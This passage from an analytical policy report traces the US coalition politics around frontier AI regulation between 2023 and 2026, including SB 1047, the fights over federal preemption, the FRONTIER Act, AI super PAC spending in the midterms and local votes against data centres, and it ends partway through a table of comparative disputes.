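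Meta has a reason to want its rivals under the same rules, because teenagers who reach their daily limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the total, almost a third, only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt comparable restrictions and pay the states a matching sum. Meta's limits on minors would then tighten too. Meta publicly called on the other companies to join, even though it would then owe more.

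In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms, about a week after the government introduced the bill. More than 140 academics and child-welfare organisations had criticised the idea, but the government and the main opposition party both supported it, so the critics' disagreements hardly affected the vote. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that do not take reasonable steps to keep younger children out. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January, according to the Australian government. That figure does not measure how many children stopped using social media, since one child may have several accounts and can open another with a false age.

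## Frontier AI laws in the United States, 2023 to 2026

American states have moved faster than Congress on frontier AI, as they have on social media. By 2025 the main federal question was whether Congress should override the states, and that question brought together groups that had been quarrelling since before any frontier AI laws existed.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models published a reply. They also wanted regulation, but they thought the letter distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice.

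### Who wants AI restrained

The groups that want limits on AI have different fears, and most of them would regulate different things.

| Group | Main fears | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk groups, such as the Center for AI Safety and Encode | AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, or that escapes human control | Published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports; a minority want a halt |
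| AI ethics and civil-rights groups | Biased decisions about jobs, loans and policing; surveillance | Tests for discrimination, notice to the people affected, a right to appeal |
| Unions | Layoffs, and software that monitors or manages workers | Advance notice, bargaining rights, human staff in some jobs |
| Artists | Companies that copy their work, voices or faces | Consent, payment, disclosure of training data |
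| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that encourage self-harm or sexual talk with minors | Age limits, design rules, the right to sue |
| Populists of the right | Technology companies' power over families, workers and states | State authority over AI; for some, federal approval of advanced models |
| Populists of the left | A few companies taking most of the wealth and power | Protection for workers, limits on data centres |

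Few of these demands conflict. A company could test a hiring program for bias and also report a dangerous malfunction in a frontier model. The groups compete more for legislators' attention than over policy, and they can split when a bill gives one of them what it wants in a way that hurts another.

Some demands already cross party lines. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, as Reason (2025) reported. The following month the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. The signatories, who had to agree only on this short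 statement, included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

### Two research fields that seldom write together

The quarrel of 2023 was partly between the academic fields of AI safety, which includes work on catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which deals more with bias and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in these fields write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. Then they drew a network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers, linking those who had written together.

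In this network, 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field. Out of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers, and 169 joined one of each. The same-field share is lower when each field is counted separately (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics), because all 169 cross-field links count in both totals. If people had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about half the links would have joined people in the same field.

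The fields probably overlap more than this suggests. About 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that contradicts their own definitions. Exclusive authors have papers in only one field, so a safety author and an ethics author could never have written one together, and there would be no links between the fields. They seem to have assigned the mixed authors to one side or the other.

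Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the general structure of academic networks. The distance between authors is better evidence of separation, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

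Co-authorship is weak evidence about political coalitions. The network doesn't include unions, parents or lobbyists, and two organisations can oppose the same bill without sharing any research interests, as groups from both fields did in 2025. The separation between the fields may still matter indirectly, because people who never work together have fewer chances to build the kind of trust that held the European smoke-free campaign together.

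### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire an outside auditor every year, and to take reasonable care to prevent the model from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

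The sponsoring organisations were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which mainly works on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported the bill.

These supporters needed a majority for a particular text, a situation that should divide a coalition. Yet Wiener's main supporters stayed with him even after he weakened the bill in August by dropping a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and by limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

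Groups with other priorities could support SB 1047 more easily because they had their own bills. In 2024 California's legislators also considered a bill on discrimination by automated systems, which failed, and passed laws that protected actors from unauthorised digital copies and required companies to publish summaries of their training data. SAG-AFTRA could support SB 1047 without giving up anything it wanted for actors.

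The AI companies split more visibly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, only partly broke with those three companies. It asked for changes in July, got many of them, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not formally endorse the bill. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill.

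Democrats were also divided. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected proven ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Gebru and Bender had made a similar objection to the pause letter.

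Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and that small models could also be dangerous. Disunity among the bill's supporters can't have been the main reason for the veto, since both chambers had passed it comfortably. But because fellow Democrats had criticised the bill, he could veto it without appearing to do Google and Meta a favour.

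### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill by one vote. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI, with almost no federal rules to replace them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

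The clause threatened every group in the table above. Parents could lose state laws on chatbots, musicians could lose Tennessee's law against imitating their voices, and civil-rights groups could lose Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Catastrophic-risk groups had few state laws to lose, but they still expected to win some after SB 1047. More than 140 organisations signed a letter against the clause, and 40 attorneys general, 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors wrote letters of their own. Bannon, Hawley and the main labour unions also opposed it.

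These opponents did not have to agree on how to regulate AI, or even on whether states would do it well. Some of the governors mainly objected to the federal government telling them what to do.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to win over some of the ban's opponents. On 29 June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. This was a typical partial concession, which gave parents and musicians a reason to drop their opposition but left the ban in place for everyone else.

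The offer failed within about a day. An offer can divide a coalition only if the members it is aimed at believe they will get what it promises, and child-safety groups doubted this one. The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the groups expected companies to argue in court that almost any law placed such a burden. Blackburn withdrew her support, saying that the people who most needed the protections had found the wording unacceptable. She then proposed removing the whole clause.

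The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. As in the tobacco vote of May 1998, the margin exaggerates the agreement, because even Cruz voted to remove the clause once it had clearly lost.

The industry was less united than its trade associations made it look. Most large companies wanted one national rule, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt because AI was changing so quickly.

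In November 2025, Republicans were again looking for a way to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

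The campaign against state laws also divided Republicans. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill that the White House called "unfixable". The bill died in the state senate, but Fiefia then won a seat there by defeating a sitting senator, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

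### What California and New York gave up

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along the lines they recommended. It dropped the duty to prevent catastrophes and the requirement to be able to shut a model down. Large developers would instead have to publish their safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raised concerns. An early version still required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025.

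New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on bringing it closer to California's law. Before she signed it in December, its sponsors agreed to drop that prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (California generally allows 15 days) and gained an office in the Department of Financial Services with some power to write rules.

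| | Duty to prevent catastrophic harm | Outside audits | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Yes | None |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | No | No | None |
| RAISE Act (signed 2025) | No, removed before signature | No | None |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | No | Yes | Blocks laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Limited: emergency orders can suspend a model | Yes | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

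The concessions weakened SB 53. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that companies can comply with the law by publishing documents that contain very little. His example is xAI, which published a plan he calls "barebones" although Musk often warns about superintelligence. The law gives California no realistic way to demand more. In May 2026, Illinois legislators went further and passed a bill requiring audits, but companies will choose and pay their auditors. Unless somebody sets standards for auditors, Bullock expects them to compete by being easy on their customers.

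Both laws fit poorly with the idea that bargaining divides opponents. Their sponsors gave up most of what had made the original bills strong, but the main groups supporting the bills did not publicly turn on each other the way tobacco-control groups had in 1997. One reason may be that the governors could veto the bills and had made their terms clear, so nobody could claim that a better version was available that year.

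A second reason is probably more important. When Wiener gave up audits, the catastrophic-risk groups lost something they wanted, but the unions, artists and parents lost nothing, because their own state laws stayed in force. With a federal law that overrides state laws, however, one group can get what it wants by giving up laws that matter mostly to others.

### The federal exchange of June 2026

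On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with revenues above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to audits by government-licensed organisations. In return, Congress would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

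The timing fits the pattern in which proponents make offers to opponents who have become a threat. Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban, which offered almost nothing in exchange. By 2026, the ban had lost in the Senate and three states had passed frontier laws. According to Bullock, Trahan agreed to a deal after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities.

On paper, the draft gave catastrophic-risk groups much more than any state had. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. Under it, federal officials could set minimum standards for safety plans and withdraw the licences of lax auditors, and they have far more staff and expertise than Illinois. One might therefore have expected these groups to accept the exchange and leave the coalition.

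Most refused. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control and supported its audits, but did not think they justified overriding the states. Bullock himself concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

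Groups with other concerns had even less reason to accept. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union called their answer a "hard no". The sponsors had offered workers better data on AI and jobs, and more disclosure when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs, but neither measure would prevent a layoff. They defended these terms in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Artists stood to lose California's law on disclosing training data, which Trahan's office listed among the laws the draft would override. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said the draft traded away child-safety and civil-rights laws "for nothing in return".

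More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Trahan also faced opposition from advocacy groups in her state, including Common Cause and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). In Congress, the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", while a House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft was too weak.

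### What "development" covers

Much of the argument was about how many laws the clause would block. Trahan told her critics that states would keep their authority over how people use and deploy AI. Her office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but did not explain how that differed from preempting them. The Washington Examiner, by contrast, reported that the Illinois law would survive.

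Bullock thought the clause would reach much further than the three frontier laws. Courts could read "specifically regulating" in two ways. Under a facial test, the clause would block only laws whose text names AI development. Under a functional test, it would also block laws that companies can obey only by changing how they develop a model. Judges have tended to prefer the functional test because states could otherwise evade a federal law by rewording their own. When California banned the sale of meat from slaughterhouses that mistreated pigs, for example, the Supreme Court treated the ban as a rule about slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government.

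Idaho's law on children's chatbots, for example, applies to whoever operates the chatbot. Bullock thought a court might still block it as a regulation of development if a company could stop its chatbot from flirting with minors only by retraining the model. He was more confident that the clause would override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

He was most concerned about the laws that states had not yet passed. Suppose the federal framework is worth 10 units of safety a year and the existing state laws are worth 6. Over three years the framework gives 30 units. If states would otherwise improve their laws by 1 unit each year, those laws would give 7 + 8 + 9 = 24, and a catastrophic-risk group should take the deal. If the improvement would be 3 units a year, the laws would give 9 + 12 + 15 = 36, and the group should refuse. Two groups with the same fears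 can therefore disagree about the deal because they expect different things from state legislatures.

A group that cares only about children or artists gains almost nothing from the federal framework, so it should refuse unless the clause leaves the laws protecting them intact.

Bullock therefore predicted that if the bill blocked only the state laws it replaced, most catastrophic-risk groups would support it or stay neutral, and child-safety advocates and others might do the same.

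### A narrower bill

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the part about frontier models. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reported that the changes took account of critics who had found the preemption too broad. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. It would leave in place laws protecting minors, rules for companies that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone.

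The bill also gave the Commerce Department power to suspend a model in an emergency, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, this would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, and a developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a new model, Fable 5, without any such procedure. Companies therefore had a reason to want the bill that was unrelated to state laws.

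Within a week, several catastrophic-risk groups spoke more favorably of the bill. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Secure AI Now and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on audits, also praised it. A sponsor's office has reason to select favorable quotations, and most of these people asked for further changes. AVERI, for instance, did not want states to lose their laws before the federal replacements were ready.

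ARI was more critical. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the changes but objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the audits would take years to set up. The three-year limit had also been removed, so the narrower ban on state laws would be permanent. He feared that loose drafting might let courts extend the ban to laws that protect patients and consumers. He also disliked letting the company that made a dangerous model decide whether to release it.

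This is a difference in emphasis more than a split. Encode, AVERI and ARI all wanted a federal law and wanted this one amended, and none publicly demanded that Congress pass it unchanged. The June draft had kept the groups together because it threatened nearly all of them. The July bill threatened fewer, and the groups started to evaluate it separately. That is roughly what the blocking theory predicts, although the catastrophic-risk groups changed their position only after the sponsors had dropped much of what other groups objected to.

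The industry was also divided. NetChoice had complained that the June draft's audits could expose trade secrets, while TechNet, another trade association, called the draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the revised bill. The three leading developers had each published their own plan for a federal law, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Because they now wanted a law, they no longer had the advantage of only needing to block one.

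### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had not become law by early December. No AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act and the Kids Online Safety Act will expire in early January unless they pass first, and Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). AI money and data centres played a part in the election that gave Democrats this control.

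The result has improved the opponents' bargaining position. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline under which federal law would be a floor. States could keep or pass stricter laws, and federal law would override only weaker ones. The House had made a similar change to its children's online safety bill in June. A floor would let the catastrophic-risk groups have their federal audits while parents, artists and unions kept any state law that protects them better.

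It would also remove much of the industry's reason for accepting federal audits, which was to avoid fifty sets of state rules, because every state could still set stricter ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association is still arguing for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute commentary, expects that threat to favour a lighter bill. If Londono is right, the sponsors may have to offer some preemption again.

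The wording of a floor could also cause trouble, because somebody has to decide which state laws are "more protective". That would be hard if, for example, a state required audits twice as often as the federal government but gave companies a month longer to report an accident.

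## AI money and data centres in the 2026 US elections

Oil and food companies that broke with their industries mostly announced that they could accept a new rule. Before the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, parts of the AI industry went further and paid for rival election campaigns.

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission and name the candidate it supports or opposes, so outsiders can follow most of the money.

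### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*).

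Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads its nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and has now given a total of $40 million, by Gage's count. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while its opponents spent heavily.

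Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PACs. The condition probably matters less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action does not name its donors, so outsiders cannot check whether this happens.

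The two networks disagree less than their fight suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some regulation. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denied that the group opposed state laws and said it had supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Carson opposed preemption in June, but in July he said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The networks mostly disagree about how much regulation Congress must pass before it overrides state laws.

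Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had a different strategy: they spent their general-election money attacking candidates they linked to the industry, nearly all of them Republicans. Gage calls the groups populists because they think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. AI workers and unions of teachers and professors fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together.

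Public First wants both parties to take up AI safety, so it has one arm for each, as Leading the Future does. The populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI companies. Each approach can hinder the other. If attacking AI companies becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans have less reason to vote for AI rules, which normally need 60 votes in the Senate. But any Republican Public First helps elect also strengthens a party whose House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

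Conflicting tactics count as fragmentation, though this was a mild case. Gage's lists include no candidate whom Public First supported and the populists attacked.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight between the networks was over Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a stricter act than the one the governor signed. Super PACs that want AI regulated spent about $19 million supporting him, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Lower figures leave out some of these groups, such as Stan's figure of about $15 million for Public First alone. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35.0% to 39.1%, by the count in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

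Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Lasher, was no friendlier to the network. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which Jack Schlossberg, who came third, had called "watered down". Gizmodo noted before the vote that the network had endorsed none of Bores's rivals, possibly because they did not share its views either. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

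It is also doubtful that AI money decided the race. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they pushed AI rules without the industry's agreement, and Public First wanted them to expect help. A legislator watching this primary would have seen $8 million of attacks and more than twice as much support. The threat would have been much more frightening if all the AI money had been on the same side.

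### What the spending totals count

Published totals for AI election money range from about $72 million to more than $200 million, mainly because some measure spending and others measure fundraising. Besides Gage and CNBC, the main sources are White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) and Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

| Total | What it counts | Source |
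|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs, as recorded on 6 November by a tracker that the news site Transformer runs | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, from filings up to 3 November | White |
| $107 million | Money AI super PACs had raised by mid-August, when they had spent $55.5 million | Chenoweth |
| Over $200 million | Money the two largest networks said in July that they had raised | CNBC |

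The $110 million sometimes given for AI spending is probably the fundraising total from August, rounded up. The two lower figures both measure spending but seem to include different groups and filings. For the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, for example, the tracker shows $3.2 million of AI industry money, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports nearly $4.1 million.

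Of the $72.3 million, Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million and the groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. From Olson's arithmetic, we would expect the reverse. But as in Oliver and Marwell's examples, a few rich and committed donors were enough to put the pro-regulation side ahead, and some of them worked in the AI industry.

### The general election

Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to competitive general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

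| | Bets that paid off | Bets that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Candidates in safe seats, and Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat | Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Democrats Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California); Republican Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) |
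| Populist groups | Ten candidates they attacked, nine of them Republicans, all lost | None |

Gage gives the populists' record as 11 out of 11, but that covers only ten people, because both groups attacked Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, and he is counted twice.

Party predicts these results better than AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage names 18 Republicans whom AI groups supported or opposed, including three backed by an allied conservative group, and 17 of them lost, regardless of which side had spent on them. The populists' perfect record is therefore less impressive than it sounds. If each of their ten targets had an 85% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 20% of the time. The real chance was higher because a national swing moves many races at once.

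Win rates are also a poor guide because super PACs choose their races. White describes them giving modest sums to near-certain winners, which rewards friendly politicians and improves the group's record. By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries and one had lost. In the autumn it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. This spending is hard to explain as part of a campaign against regulation, but it makes sense as an attempt to be on good terms with a likely winner.

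Many voters also had no way of knowing that AI was the issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a $372,000 advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called a candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Candidates talked about it more openly. Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

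Surveys differ on how much voters cared about AI and data centres. Rogelberg reported in June that AI came 29th of 39 issues when Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Opinion may have changed in between, but the questions were also different. A voter can call many issues major factors, and can rank AI 29th while being very angry about a nearby data centre.

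### Forty votes against data centres

The local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on data centres directly. The industry lost 40 of 41 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) lists measures in ten states and reports that 77% of voters voted against the data centres.

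Local residents did much of the campaigning. Citizens, rather than elected officials, began more than half of the measures. In Ohio, where almost half the votes took place, the bipartisan grassroots movement Conserve Ohio supported charter changes in ten cities and villages. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. An affiliate of Leading the Future had spent heavily in the state. Elsewhere the campaigns drew on older fights over pollution. In Memphis, for example, Black-led groups had been challenging Elon Musk's xAI over emissions from its data centre.

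These campaigns had little to do with frontier AI. Voters' main concerns were electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mahoney that people nearly always brought up their utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors.

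Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and 350 oppose a data centre because of their power bills, 250 because of the land and water it would use, and 100 because they fear advanced AI. A ban on the data centre passes by 700 to 300. If the developer promises to build its own power plant and the 350 voters worried about their bills believe it, the ban fails by 650 to 350. If the developer moves to the next county instead, 600 of the 700 opponents have what they wanted, and the AI company can still train its model.

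Opponents of data centres therefore won without a common programme, as the European opponents of GM crops had, because each vote was about whether to block something. The measures ranged from outright bans to conditions on tax breaks. Merchant describes the winners as "united in opposition", which is accurate if it means that they shared only their opposition.

The politicians who benefited want different things. James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end his state's tax exemption for data centres, while the state's new governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium on building them. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, has called for a ban on superintelligent AI. These demands do not conflict, but majority support for one does not imply majority support for the others. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Casey Newton,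 who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, warned after the election that regulating AI is harder than banning data centres, which companies can move to other states or countries.

### A divided industry with allies on the other side

Anthropic's support for Public First was both a split in the industry and an alliance with the industry's opponents. Anthropic builds frontier models, but it paid an organisation to resist federal preemption of state laws, which much of the industry wanted. Public First Action is a separate organisation with other donors, and its leader runs a group that had opposed preemption in June, so it and Anthropic fit the definition of a coalition. Philip Morris was in a similar position when it supported tobacco regulation alongside the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

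Leading the Future's donors complain, as Philip Morris's critics did, that regulation protects established companies. Anthropic may well expect to cope with regulation better than a small company would. But OpenAI could cope at least as well, and its president donated to Leading the Future, so the advantage of being large cannot explain why people at the two companies disagree. Beliefs about the danger of AI probably explain some of the disagreement, and a wish to please employees and customers who share those beliefs may also contribute.

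OpenAI was also split. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI staff, and that another donor, Ron Conway, regretted giving. Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google have given money to Public First. Oil companies that broke with their industry over methane had to worry about their peers, whereas Brockman faced opposition from his own staff for defending what many AI investors wanted.

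The alliance has a drawback for the opponents too. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to "make AI money politically toxic". Taken literally, that aim includes Anthropic's money. Lasher has already shown that a supporter of AI regulation can win applause by rejecting both companies. Guardrails Alliance itself takes donations from people who work in AI, so it presumably objects to some AI money more than to the rest.

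In the spring Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, told Fox News that success in the primaries had let the network support more candidates who understood the need for a national framework. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the November election, Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, in a statement that Stan quotes.

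A strategy that depends on allies in both parties should look bad in a year when one party loses almost everywhere. The network still has just over $20 million, and Hashim and Irwin expect it to return with a more partisan plan.

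## Whether splits change what gets regulated

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot votes in 2026 without a common programme, while American health groups lost their tobacco bill in 1998 after a year of public quarrels. Thirteen disputes give some support to the idea that united movements win and divided ones lose, but also several reasons to doubt it.

| Dispute | What each side wanted | Who split, and what set it off | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
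|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane rule, US, 2016–21 | Opponents: federal limits on leaks. Industry: no rule | Industry, as stopping leaks got cheaper and investors pressed | Rule rescinded, then restored | Which party held power |
| Tobacco settlement, US, 1997–98 | Opponents: FDA control and large payments. Industry: protection from lawsuits | Health groups, over the industry's offer | No law, and a narrower contract with 46 states | Republican senators and industry advertising |
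| Tobacco Act, US, 2003–09 | Opponents: FDA control. Most companies: none | Both: Philip Morris backed a bill, and health advocates disagreed about its terms | FDA control, with concessions | Democrats won the White House and Congress |
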